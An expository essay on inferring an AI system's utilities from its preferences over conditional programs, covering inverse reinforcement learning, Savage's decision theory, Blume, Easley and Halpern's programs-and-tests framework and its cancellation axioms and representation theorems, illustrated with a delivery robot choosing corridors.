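# Inferring an AI system's utilities from its preferences over programs, without a fixed state space

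## Reward inference, and the states it takes for granted

Reward inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or an AI system. In machine learning, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches an agent act and looks for a reward function, a table of numbers for how good each situation is, that would explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of it. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong reward function as long as the machine drives correctly, but someone who wants to know what the driver wants needs the reward function itself to be right.

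The usual methods of reward inference start from a list of states, the situations the agent can be in, written by the observer. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) instead derives the states, along with the agent's beliefs and utilities, from the agent's preferences over written conditional plans. The open question is whether the paper's theorem can free reward inference from its reliance on the observer's list, particularly for AI systems that have learned their own picture of the world.

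### Preferences, beliefs and utilities

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a lift to a post room. The left corridor takes one minute if the door at its far end is open, but six if the door is locked, because the robot has to turn back. The right corridor always takes four minutes.

A *preference relation* records, for any options A and B, whether the agent considers B at least as good as A. Decision theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, also ranks C at least as high as A. A *utility function* u assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent considers B at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists. Only the order of the numbers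 matters, so any other numbers in the same order would represent the same preferences.

To find out how much better one option is than another, the observer needs *probability*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how likely something is. The standard method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses a lottery between the best and the worst option. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot is indifferent between four minutes for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of one minute and a 60 per cent chance of six. If one minute has utility 1 and six minutes has utility 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.4, so four minutes also has utility 0.4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer,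 so if u fits the preferences, a·u + b also fits them for any positive a and any b.

Nobody gives the robot the odds on the door, though, so it has to rely on its own beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the best-known theory of such choices in 1954. In his theory, a *state* is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with and cares about. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

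| Act | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | one minute | six minutes |
| Go right | four minutes | four minutes |

If P(s) is the agent's probability for state s and f(s) is the outcome of act f in that state, then the expected utility of f is the sum of P(s)·u(f(s)) over all states. Going right has an expected utility of 0.4. The expected utility of going left equals the probability that the door is open, so an agent that maximizes expected utility goes left when it puts that probability above 0.4.

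Savage worked backwards from preferences to probabilities and utilities. He proved that any agent whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms ranks those acts by expected utility, for some probability P and utility u. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. For example, an agent that would rather bet on the door being open than on it being locked, for the same prize, must think it more likely to be open. That inference works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent in either state, which Savage had to assume as an axiom. He also needed preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts no robot could perform, such as arriving in one minute although the door is locked.

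A result of this kind is a *representation theorem*. It shows that the agent's preferences are the same *as if* it were maximizing expected utility with that P and that u. As Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* explains, the agent need not compute expected utilities or even have the concept. The theorem also doesn't establish that P and u are what the agent really believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that an agent could satisfy Savage's axioms with preferences quite disconnected from its actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might match its psychology better. They still argue, by inference to the best explanation, that if someone's choices fit the formula, the most likely reason is that beliefs and desires of roughly that shape produce them. This inference seems fair for people, because we know a good deal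 about them besides their choices, but it needs more support for a trained network.

Even the "as if" claim depends on the choice of states. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by the economist Kamil Grabiszewski about finite decision problems of Savage's kind. If the preferences are complete, transitive and monotone (roughly, an act with better outcomes is never ranked lower), they obey expected utility over some other set of states and outcomes, however badly they violate it over the original states. So "this agent maximizes expected utility" has little content until someone specifies the states and outcomes.

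### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The robot's trip involved a single choice. For longer stretches of behaviour, researchers use the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states and actions, the *dynamics* (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a starting distribution, a *reward* for each state or step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "State" means something slightly different here than it does for Savage, whose states settle everything the agent is uncertain about, once and for all. A state in a Markov decision process is the situation at one moment, and the agent's actions help determine the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for a policy that collects as much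 discounted reward as possible.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the task round: given the process without its reward, and given a policy known to be optimal, find the reward. Their solution for a finite set of states fits on one line, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it in a convenient form. Number the actions afresh in each state so that the one the policy picks is always action 1. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, Pₐ the table under some other action a, and r the unknown list of rewards, one for each state. The long-run value v of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

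v = r + γP₁v, and therefore v = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to better states, which means that P₁v is at least as large as Pₐv in every state. Substituting for v gives

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Many rewards r pass this test, including one that is the same everywhere. As a rule of thumb for choosing among them, Ng and Russell prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

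The method works well when given the right inputs. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a simulated 16-by-16 grid in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going astray. The reward they recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match in direction), and the best policy under it agreed with the expert's in 94 per cent of the squares. But the experimenters had defined both the expert's states and the observer's list of states, and they used the grid's squares for both.

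### What the observer has to supply

The observer supplies everything in that inequality except r. In the program that Zhu and colleagues publish, the user must first fill in the number of states, the discount factor, the transition table for the optimal action and those for all the others. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, list similar prior knowledge for the classical method: a fully observable state space, the action space and known transition probabilities. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best reward with a probability distribution over rewards, but they still took the dynamics as given.

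Later methods relax some of these assumptions. Skalse and Abate note that an observer may or may not know the dynamics, the starting distribution and the discount factor. The states and actions are harder to do without, because a policy is a function from states to actions, and the observer needs both sets to describe what the agent was seen to do, as Skalse and Abate explain in a footnote. The list of states also limits which preferences the observer can infer. Since r has one entry for each state, it cannot represent the agent caring about a difference between two situations that the observer has listed as one state.

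The observer also supplies a rule that links reward to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. The simplest rule is that the agent acts optimally. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the long-run value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. Under a third rule, the agent gives up some reward to make its behaviour more random.

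Skalse and Abate prove that under the standard rules, even a slight error in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. A nearly correct model of the agent's world therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, though the proof doesn't establish how often such large errors occur.

One natural response is to infer the agent's beliefs together with its reward. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) does this for simulated agents that catch fireflies in virtual reality, a task borrowed from neuroscience. It assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of the task and may be wrong only about its parameters. An observer can therefore discover that the agent has the wrong value for a parameter, but the method cannot represent an agent that divides the task into different states than the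 observer does.

### When the agent's states are not the observer's

An AI system that learned its *world model*, its own representation of states and dynamics, may well group situations differently from the observer, merging some that the observer keeps apart and splitting others that the observer treats as one. No one gives such a system a list of states. Training adjusts an internal summary of what the system has seen until the summary is good enough for predicting what comes next or earning reward, and any grouping that achieves this will do.

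In the robot example, the cleaners who lock the door on the left also switch off the corridor lights, and over many trips the robot has learned to use the lights to decide which way to turn. In a hundred trips, it turns left the sixty times the lights are on and right the forty times they are off, so it never runs into the locked door.

The observer's list of states includes positions on the floor plan but not lights. From the logs, the observer knows that the door is open six times in ten. According to the list, the robot starts every trip in the same state, and from there it turns left sixty times and right forty. An optimal agent takes only optimal actions, so the two turns must be equally good. By the observer's dynamics, going left is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The observer therefore concludes that a four-minute trip has utility 0.6, when the true figure is 0.4. Assuming Boltzmann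 rationality instead does not help much. Odds of sixty to forty mean that β times the difference in value is about 0.41, so the observer infers that the robot wavers, with a slight preference for left, when in fact it never wavered.

The error matters as soon as somebody uses the inferred utility to make a decision. Suppose another planner routes parcels, on the robot's behalf, through a building where the door is open half the time and no lights show whether it is open. Going left is worth 0.5. The planner goes right because the inferred utility of four minutes is 0.6, but the robot's own utility for four minutes is 0.4, so the planner should have gone left.

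Adding the lights to the list corrects the mistake here, but it also leaves the robot's utility for four minutes undetermined, because the hundred trips then fit any value between 0 and 1. The exact-looking 0.6 was a by-product of leaving the lights out of the state. Recording everything the robot's cameras take in would not solve the problem either. Hardly any state would then occur twice, and someone would still have to decide which differences matter to the robot.

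Blume and colleagues make the same complaint about economics, where the analyst translates a problem stated in ordinary language into states and outcomes, usually without discussion. The person choosing may not act as if they used the same translation. Blume and colleagues don't think a person should have to share "the experimenter's view of the world" to count as rational.

### The argument for starting from programs

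Their alternative is to ask the agent to compare *programs*, plans such as "if the corridor lights are on then take the left corridor, else take the right corridor". If the agent's preferences over programs satisfy certain axioms, their theorem guarantees a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability and a utility for which the agent prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. That suggests a way out of the observer's difficulty:

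1. Reward inference goes wrong because the observer must supply the agent's states and beliefs.
2. Preferences over programs suffice to construct them.
3. The constructed utility is determinate enough to guide another planner.
4. Such preferences can be observed for an AI system whose world model is learned.

Therefore the theorem rescues reward inference.

Cases like the robot's hundred trips make the first premise attractive. But that premise is a claim about causes, and the observer supplies the rule linking reward to behaviour as well as the states. If most of the error comes from that rule, better states will not fix it. The second premise rests on the theorem, so it depends on what the axioms require of an agent and exactly what the proof constructs.

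The third raises the question of uniqueness, which is whether all the utility functions that fit the agent's preferences would lead a planner to the same choice. In the robot's case, a planner would send the parcel down one corridor with 0.4 and a different one with 0.6. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that any nontrivial decision problem has many representations of Savage's kind.

The fourth premise concerns the data. Inverse reinforcement learning works from recorded behaviour, which a robot produces by doing its job. A preference between two programs is a comparison of whole plans, most of which the robot will never carry out. Somebody also has to choose the words for the plans' statements about the world, and an observer who has never noticed the lights will not think to write a program that mentions them.

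## Programs and tests in place of states and outcomes

### The objection to Savage

Blume and colleagues complain that the analyst has to write Savage's lists of states and outcomes. In their example, an investor may hear that the broker recommends IBM or that the broker recommends Alphabet, and can buy IBM, buy Alphabet or do nothing. Nobody gives the investor a list of possible states of the world.

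Savage defined a state as a description of the world that leaves no relevant aspect undescribed, but he did not specify which aspects are relevant. In an earlier version of their paper, Blume and colleagues point out that in Savage's account the decision maker constructs the states while thinking about the problem. Later theorists treated the states as part of the problem. Blume and colleagues return to the older idea and suppose that people arrive at states by asking, for example, in what circumstances one choice would turn out better than another.

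An experiment on expected utility jointly tests whether people maximize it and whether they see the problem as the experimenter does. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, uses a puzzle of Daniel Ellsberg's to show that a small change in how the problem is modelled can reverse the experiment's conclusion. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If there is one state for each colour, no probabilities justify both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires green to be more likely than red.

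Schipper then imagines a participant who slightly distrusts the experimenter. This person assigns each colour a probability of 30/91 and the remaining 1/91 to a fourth state, in which only the bets on red and on "green or blue" pay. If a winning bet pays $100, the expected value is about $34 for red, $33 for green, $67 for "green or blue" and $66 for "red or blue". The puzzling choices now maximize expected value. Schipper has no evidence that people reason this way, but the choices alone don't rule it out.

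The economists Blume and Easley and the computer scientist Halpern proposed a remedy that borrows from programming. They presented it in May 2004 at a conference Karl Vind had organized. *Redoing the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2006) is a short version, published at a conference on knowledge representation, a branch of AI. The full journal article appeared in 2021.

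### The language

The language starts from a finite list of *primitive tests* and a finite list of *primitive choices*. Each primitive test is a true-or-false statement about the world, for example that the economy will be strong next year. A primitive choice is a basic option with no stated conditions, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". For a delivery robot, let t be the primitive test "the door is locked", and let a and b be the primitive choices "take the right corridor" and "take the left corridor".

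If t₁ and t₂ are tests, then so are "t₁ and t₂" and "not t₁". Other connectives can be defined using "and" and "not". For example, "t₁ or t₂" is short for "not (not t₁ and not t₂)".

Every primitive choice is a *program*. If t is a test and x and y are programs, then "if t then x else y" is a program too. Programs can therefore nest, as in "if the door is locked then a else (if the lights are on then b else a)". Following a program always ends in a single primitive choice, however deep the nesting, and the language has no construct for sequences such as "do this, then do that".

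A richer language adds lotteries. If x and y are programs and r is a number from 0 to 1, then rx + (1 − r)y is also a program. It is an instruction to follow x with probability r and y otherwise, using a device with known odds. Lotteries and conditions can nest inside each other in any order.

All of these programs are strings of symbols, so "if t then a else b" and "if not t then b else a" are different programs, even though both lead to the same choice whether or not the door is locked. Treating them as different makes it possible to model an agent that doesn't notice they are equivalent. Blume and colleagues use this to model framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

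### From programs to Savage's acts

Suppose someone proposes a set S of states and a set O of outcomes. A *test interpretation* π assigns to each test the set of states in which it is true. It is *standard* if it follows the usual logic of "and" and "not":

π(t₁ and t₂) = π(t₁) ∩ π(t₂)

π(not t) = S − π(t)

A *choice interpretation* ρ assigns to each program an act in Savage's sense. The proposer only needs to fix it for the primitive choices, since a rule covers the rest. In state s,

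ρ(if t then x else y)(s) = ρ(x)(s) if s is in π(t), and ρ(y)(s) otherwise.

In the richer language, an act assigns each state a probability distribution over outcomes. In each state, the distribution for rx + (1 − r)y is the average of those for x and y, with weights r and 1 − r.

For the earlier robot, which preferred short trips, the rule uses the states and travel times to turn "if t then a else b" into an act that takes four minutes if the door is locked and one minute if it is open. But S, O, π and ρ are all part of somebody's representation of the problem, and a different set of outcomes would turn the same program into a different act.

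Agents usually know something about how tests are related. A *theory* is the set of tests that the agent takes to be true whatever happens, and a test interpretation respects the theory if those tests hold in every state. The robot had learned that the corridor lights are on exactly when the door is unlocked. If its theory contains that test, then "if the lights are on then b else a" is equivalent to "if the door is locked then a else b", because every standard interpretation that respects the theory turns both programs into the same act. An observer who knows nothing about the cleaners would see the programs as two different plans.

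### From atoms to primitive choices

Programs can also be described without mentioning states or outcomes. An *atom* is a complete list of which primitive tests are true and which are false, so n primitive tests give 2ⁿ atoms. An atom also determines whether each longer test is true, because longer tests are built from primitive tests using only "and" and "not". It therefore determines which primitive choice a program ends in.

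This means that each program x corresponds to a function f from atoms to primitive choices. For a primitive choice, f gives that choice for every atom. For "if t then x else y", it gives whatever x gives for the atoms in which t is true, and whatever y gives for the others. The nested program above, "if the door is locked then a else (if the lights are on then b else a)", becomes:

| Atom | Primitive choice |
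|---|---|
| Door locked, lights on | a |
| Door locked, lights off | a |
| Door unlocked, lights on | b |
| Door unlocked, lights off | a |

The robot's theory rules out the first and last rows. In the two remaining rows, the program does exactly the same thing as "if the door is locked then a else b". Working out which atoms a theory allows is harder when there are many tests. Blume and colleagues note that checking even one test against a theory is NP-complete, which puts it among the standard hard problems of computer science.

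In the richer language, the function gives a probability for each primitive choice. For example, ½a + ½(if t then b else a) gives even odds of a and b if the door is locked, and a for certain if it isn't.

The table looks like one of Savage's, with atoms as states and primitive choices in place of outcomes. Because programs specify choices the agent can make rather than outcomes, they avoid a problem that Schipper describes in Savage's theory. Take two actions, owning a firm or not owning it, and two consequences, $100 or nothing. A state specifies the consequence of each action, so there are four states, and the theory requires preferences over all sixteen functions from states to consequences. Twelve of these assign to some state a consequence that neither action could produce there, such as $100 in the state where both actions yield nothing.

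A program can depend on a test that the agent cannot check in time. For example, nobody can follow "if the economy will be strong next year then buy, else sell" today, but an investor may well have a view on whether it would be a good plan.

### Four programs for one robot

Consider another robot in the same building, with t as its only primitive test and a and b as its only primitive choices. It has infinitely many programs, since nesting has no limit, but only two atoms, "t" and "not t". That allows just four functions from atoms to primitive choices, so every program is equivalent to one of these four:

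| Rank | Program | Door locked | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | right | right |
| 2 | c = if t then a else b | right | left |
| 3 | d = if t then b else a | left | right |
| 4 | b | left | left |

The ranks show the robot's preferences, from best to worst. The pattern is Example 6 in the paper by Blume and colleagues. That example uses only letters, and the robot, the door and the corridors are added here to illustrate it.

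Programs a and c differ only when the door is unlocked. The robot ranks a above c, so it prefers the right corridor in that case. It also ranks a above d, which differs from a only when the door is locked, so it prefers the right corridor in that case too. Finally, it ranks c above d, so if it could have the right corridor in only one of the two cases, it would choose the case where the door is locked. Expected utility can account for these preferences if, for example, the right corridor is better by the same amount in both cases and the probability that the door is locked is above one half.

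An observer who thinks in travel times might call these preferences irrational. By the earlier figures, c is as fast as a when the door is locked and three minutes faster when it isn't, so a robot that wanted short trips could not rank a first. But the robot may have learned to avoid the left corridor for a reason unrelated to time, such as a rough floor. The observer can examine the robot's preferences over programs without first choosing a list of outcomes.

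### What is still given in advance

Someone still has to supply the primitive tests and choices. In the earlier version of their paper, Blume and colleagues write that they take the language as part of the problem, "just as Savage assumed that states were part of the description".

A test is much easier to supply than a state, because it doesn't have to describe everything relevant. Twenty short statements produce over a million atoms, which nobody has to write out. Nobody has to list the outcomes either, except in a variant of the theory for problems where the outcomes are obvious, such as sums of money.

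The approach can also model agents with different vocabularies. Blume and colleagues imagine one investor who studies price-earnings ratios and another who consults astrological tables. Neither understands the other's tests, but they can trade because both have primitive choices such as "buy 100 shares of Alphabet". In Savage's framework, an analyst would have to model both investors with a common state space.

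The list of tests still limits what an observer can discover, as it does for the observer who never noticed the lights. Blume and colleagues recognize that agents can become aware of new tests, but leave that kind of learning to future work.

The theory is also part of the problem's description, although an observer can partly check it against preferences. A test t is *null* if the agent is indifferent between "if t then x else z" and "if t then y else z" for all programs x, y and z, so that what a program does when t holds makes no difference to the agent's preferences. If the agent satisfies the main axiom, any test that its theory rules out must be null. For example, if the robot takes it for granted that the lights are off whenever the door is locked, it will be indifferent between plans that differ only in what they do when the door is locked and the lights are on. But a null test is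 not always one that the theory rules out, because an agent can also be indifferent about a case that its theory allows.

### Other theories that do without given states

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already built a decision theory on statements in the 1960s, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. As Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains, preferences, probabilities and utilities in this theory all apply to the same things, namely propositions. "The robot takes the left corridor" is a proposition like any other. Call it L, and let L₁ and L₂ be the propositions that the robot goes left with the door locked and that it goes left with the door unlocked. Then

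U(L) = [P(L₁)·U(L₁) + P(L₂)·U(L₂)] / P(L).

The utility of L is thus the average utility of the ways L could come true, weighted by their probabilities given L. L₁ splits further in the same way, for instance by whether the battery runs low. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be split like this without end, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs. Blume and colleagues use a finite language, so the splitting stops at the atoms.

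Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that it avoids gambles that would require changing how the world works. In Savage's theory, an agent may have to consider an act that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, even though a coin toss can't affect the weather. Programs also avoid most of this problem, because the only new link they create is between a test and the agent's own choice.

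The two approaches treat the agent's own actions differently. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours Jeffrey's theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about, on the grounds that such agents should be able to assign a probability to propositions such as "I choose X". Blume and colleagues keep tests separate from choices, so the robot assigns probabilities to facts about the door but not to which way it will turn.

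A different tradition starts from *menus*, sets of options from which the agent will choose later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea, which is due to David Kreps, with a dinner several months away. A diner who already knew what they would want could value a menu by its best dish, so a menu with both fish and steak would be worth no more than the better of the two alone. If the diner strictly prefers having both on the menu to either alone, they must be unsure what they will want. Kreps showed that, under weak axioms, the value of a menu x can be written as

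V(x) = Σ maxᵦ U(β, s),

where the sum runs over subjective states s and the maximum over the dishes β on the menu. Each state is a possible later preference.

Kreps's states are not unique. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent that always prefers longer menus, and give two sets of later preferences that both fit this behavior but have no preference in common. When they let menus contain lotteries and require the later preferences to obey expected utility, the set of states becomes essentially unique. But these states describe what the agent will want, so whether a door is locked matters only if it changes what the agent will want. They also don't account for plans that depend on a stated condition.

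Other theorists drop the state space. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2004), in *Subjective Distributions*, consider an agent choosing one of m urns, each with balls in up to n colours. A state would have to specify the colour drawn from every urn, which makes nᵐ states. With five urns and three colours, the agent would need 242 separate probabilities, but comparing the urns takes only ten, which give a distribution over colours for each urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive only these distributions. They take as given the acts, their physical consequences and the agent's many hypothetical preferences, one set for every possible assignment of payoffs to those consequences. They acknowledge that some consequences, such as death, can't be given arbitrary payoffs.

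Karni's *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* replaces states with *effects*, which the agent's actions can influence. For example, diet and exercise are actions, a person's later health is an effect, and an insurance policy is a bet on that effect. The probabilities of effects depend on the action, as they should, because exercise can prevent heart attacks. Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) adds plans that choose an action and a bet according to what the agent observes, such as a cholesterol reading. These plans resemble programs, but the analyst still has to list the possible observations and effects.

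*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman 1999) is the work closest to the programs approach. Lipman studies agents who do not know everything that follows from what they know. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a box that contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box holds $200 in every logically possible state, so in Savage's theory it is the same as a certain $200. But a sensible person who hasn't worked out the digit might still take the $100.

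Lipman starts with a set of pieces of information, which combinations of them are consistent, the consequences, and a preference relation for each consistent combination the agent might learn. The largest consistent combinations are the truly possible states, and they correspond closely to atoms. When the agent reacts differently to two logically equivalent pieces of information, Lipman adds impossible states in which one is true and the other false. In the example, choosing the $100 reveals a state in which the digit is 1. Blume and colleagues can model similar mistakes by allowing test interpretations that break the rules for "and" and "not".

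Their theory needs fewer kinds of data than Lipman's because it uses only one preference relation and doesn't take consequences as given. Lipman concedes that it is unclear whether anyone could observe enough of an agent's preferences under different information to test the model conclusively. With programs, preferences over whole plans already include the preferences for each case. The robot's ranking of a above d shows which corridor it prefers when the door is locked, so no one has to lock the door and ask again.

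## The cancellation axiom and the representation theorem

Expected utility can represent the robot that ranks its four programs in the order a, c, d, b, but it cannot represent every order. Blume and colleagues prove that preferences over programs without lotteries have an expected-utility representation exactly when they satisfy a single axiom, called *cancellation*. If preferences violate the axiom, no states and outcomes an observer could propose will give them such a representation.

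### Two lists with the same contents

Write x ≽ y if the agent considers x at least as good as y, and x ≻ y if, in addition, it does not consider y at least as good as x. Take two lists of options, x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, that contain the same options equally often, though perhaps in a different order. In its simplest form, cancellation is this condition:

if xᵢ ≽ yᵢ for every i from 1 to n − 1, then yₙ ≽ xₙ.

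The lists have the same contents, so neither should be better overall. If the first list's item is at least as good as the second's in every pair before the last, then the second list's item must be at least as good as the first's in the last pair.

This version is equivalent to reflexivity (x ≽ x) and transitivity. Lists with one item each give reflexivity. Pairing the list x, y, z with the list y, z, x gives transitivity, because if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then cancellation implies x ≽ z.

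Conversely, reflexive and transitive preferences satisfy cancellation. We can pair each item of the second list with its copy in the first. The chain starts at yₙ and moves to its copy, say x₄. Since x₄ ≽ y₄, it continues to y₄, then to the copy of y₄ in the first list, and so on until it reaches xₙ. Transitivity then gives yₙ ≽ xₙ. Earlier writers had noticed that cancellation implies transitivity, but Blume and colleagues believe the full equivalence is new.

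### Matching the lists atom by atom

The version of cancellation for programs uses their inner structure. The two lists no longer have to contain the same programs, but they must supply the same primitive choices, equally often, in each atom that the agent's theory allows. The conclusion is still that if xᵢ ≽ yᵢ in the first n − 1 pairs, then yₙ ≽ xₙ. Blume and colleagues call this axiom A2.

Many more pairs of lists match in this way, so the axiom is much stronger. In the robot's case, the list a, b matches the list c, d:

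| Atom | a, b | c, d |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | right, left | right, left |
| Door unlocked | right, left | left, right |

The simple version doesn't apply to these lists because no program appears in both. A2 does apply, and it requires a robot with a ≽ c to also have d ≽ b. The robot's ranking satisfies this.

Any agent that scores a program by adding up one number for each atom obeys A2. Matching lists contain the same numbers, so they have the same total score. If the first list scores at least as high in each of the first n − 1 pairs, it cannot score higher in the last pair. Expected utility is such a score, where each number is a probability times a utility.

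A2 has two consequences that are easier to judge than the axiom. First, the agent must be indifferent between programs that make the same choice in every atom its theory allows, such as "if t then a else b" and "if not t then b else a". This follows from applying A2 to lists of length one.

The other consequence is *independence*. If two programs differ only in what they do when t holds, then what they both do otherwise should not affect which is better. To derive this, suppose that "if t then x else z" is at least as good as "if t then y else z", and take these lists:

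- "if t then x else z" and "if t then y else w"
- "if t then y else z" and "if t then x else w"

The two lists match because both contain what x and y do where t holds and what z and w do where t fails. So "if t then x else w" must be at least as good as "if t then y else w". We can therefore speak of the agent's preference between x and y *given* t, without mentioning the "else" part.

### Nine programs that violate cancellation

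Reflexivity, transitivity and independence are not enough to replace cancellation. Blume and colleagues show this with an example of nine acts, which they write with bare letters but which also suits the robot. Give it a third primitive choice, waiting by the lift. With two atoms and three choices, every program is equivalent to one of nine. Write "right/left" for the program that turns right if the door is locked and left if it is unlocked. Suppose the robot ranks the nine programs as follows:

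right/right ≻ right/left ≻ left/right ≻ left/left ≻ wait/right ≻ right/wait ≻ left/wait ≻ wait/left ≻ wait/wait

The first four programs are in the same order as before. The ranking is transitive, since it is a single line from best to worst. It also satisfies independence: whatever the robot does in one case, it prefers right to left and left to waiting in the other. But consider these three comparisons:

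| First list | Second list | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| right/left | left/right | right/left |
| left/wait | wait/left | left/wait |
| wait/right | right/wait | wait/right |

In each list, right, left and wait each occur once with the door locked and once with it unlocked, so the lists match. Given the first two rows, cancellation requires right/wait to be at least as good as wait/right, but the robot prefers wait/right in the third row.

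The first row shows that going right instead of left matters more to the robot when the door is locked. The second row shows the same for going left instead of waiting. Together, these two improvements make up the improvement from waiting to going right, so that improvement should also matter more when the door is locked. But in the third row, the robot would rather have it when the door is unlocked. No assignment of numbers to the choices in each atom can reproduce this ranking.

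Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, remark that cancellation seems stronger than the combination of reflexivity, transitivity, independence and indifference between equivalent programs. The nine programs confirm this, because a robot that ranks them this way can satisfy all four conditions and still violate cancellation.

### The theorem for programs without lotteries

Blume and colleagues don't assume that the agent can compare every pair of programs. An agent may leave a comparison open because it lacks time, because the options are obscure, or because working out the answer takes too much effort. A2 is slightly too weak for such agents. Suppose that two lists match and form three pairs, where x₁ ≽ y₁ in the first pair and the other two both set x against y. For the lists to balance, y must be at least as good as x. But A2 applies only when a single pair is left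 over, so it doesn't imply y ≽ x if the agent has not compared x with y.

The stronger axiom A2′ covers this case. It allows any number of leftover pairs, as long as they are all the same, and implies that y ≽ x. The two axioms are equivalent for an agent with complete preferences, because either y ≽ x already holds, or x ≽ y holds and A2 then gives y ≽ x. The theory of comparative probability, which deals with judgements that one event is at least as likely as another, has a parallel. *A note on cancellation axioms for comparative probability* (Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, 2016) proves that the corresponding axiom for incomplete judgements is strictly stronger than the standard one.

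Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper concerns an agent's preferences over some set of programs without lotteries, which need not include every program in the language. The preferences satisfy A2′ if and only if there are

- a finite set S of states and a finite set O of outcomes,
- a standard test interpretation that respects the agent's theory,
- a choice interpretation ρ, which turns programs into acts, and
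- a set V of pairs (u, p), each consisting of a utility function on O and a probability on S,

such that x ≽ y exactly when

Σ p(s)·u(ρ(x)(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)·u(ρ(y)(s)) for every pair (u, p) in V,

where both sums run over the states. If the preferences are complete, V needs only one pair, and the theorem becomes an ordinary expected-utility theorem.

The theorem can be tested because any agent with such a representation must satisfy A2′, so a single violation rules out every representation of this kind. Grabiszewski showed that an observer who can freely choose new states and outcomes can make almost any well-behaved preferences look like expected utility. Programs restrict that freedom because every proposed set of states must be consistent with the tests and the meaning of "if … then … else".

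In Ellsberg's urn example, whether a participant violates cancellation no longer depends on a list of states, but it still depends on how someone writes down the options. Suppose the experimenter writes the bets as programs, such as "if the ball is red then take $100 else take nothing", and the participant's theory is that the ball has exactly one of the three colours. Pair the bet on red with the bet on "green or blue", and the bet on green with the bet on "red or blue". Exactly one bet in each pair pays whatever the colour, so the two lists match. Someone who prefers red to green, and also "green or blue" to "red or blue", therefore violates cancellation. Schipper's fourth state cannot remove the violation, because in that state the bet on red pays and the bet on "red or blue" does not, which breaks the rule for "or". But if the experimenter instead treats the four bets as primitive choices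 and uses no tests, any transitive ranking of them satisfies the axiom.

### The theorem for programs with lotteries

Theorem 3 does the same for the richer language, in which a program can also be a lottery between programs. Two lists now match if, in each atom, the probabilities of each primitive choice add up to the same total in both lists. Blume and colleagues call this form of the axiom A2†. They numbered the two theorems 4 and 8 in an earlier version of the paper.

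With lotteries, cancellation does break down into simpler parts. It is equivalent to reflexivity, transitivity, indifference between equivalent programs, and an independence condition for lotteries. The condition is that x ≽ y exactly when

rx + (1 − r)z ≽ ry + (1 − r)z

for every program z and every fraction r above 0 and up to 1. Mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, should not change which is better. Economists have long relied on a condition of this kind.

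The theorem needs one more axiom, A3, which rules out sudden jumps in preference. If a sequence of programs x₁, x₂, … approaches x, another sequence y₁, y₂, … approaches y, and xₖ ≽ yₖ for every k, then x ≽ y. Mathematicians call such a relation *closed*. A3 also extends the independence condition from fractions to all real numbers r. The set of programs under study must also be closed and contain every lottery between its members.

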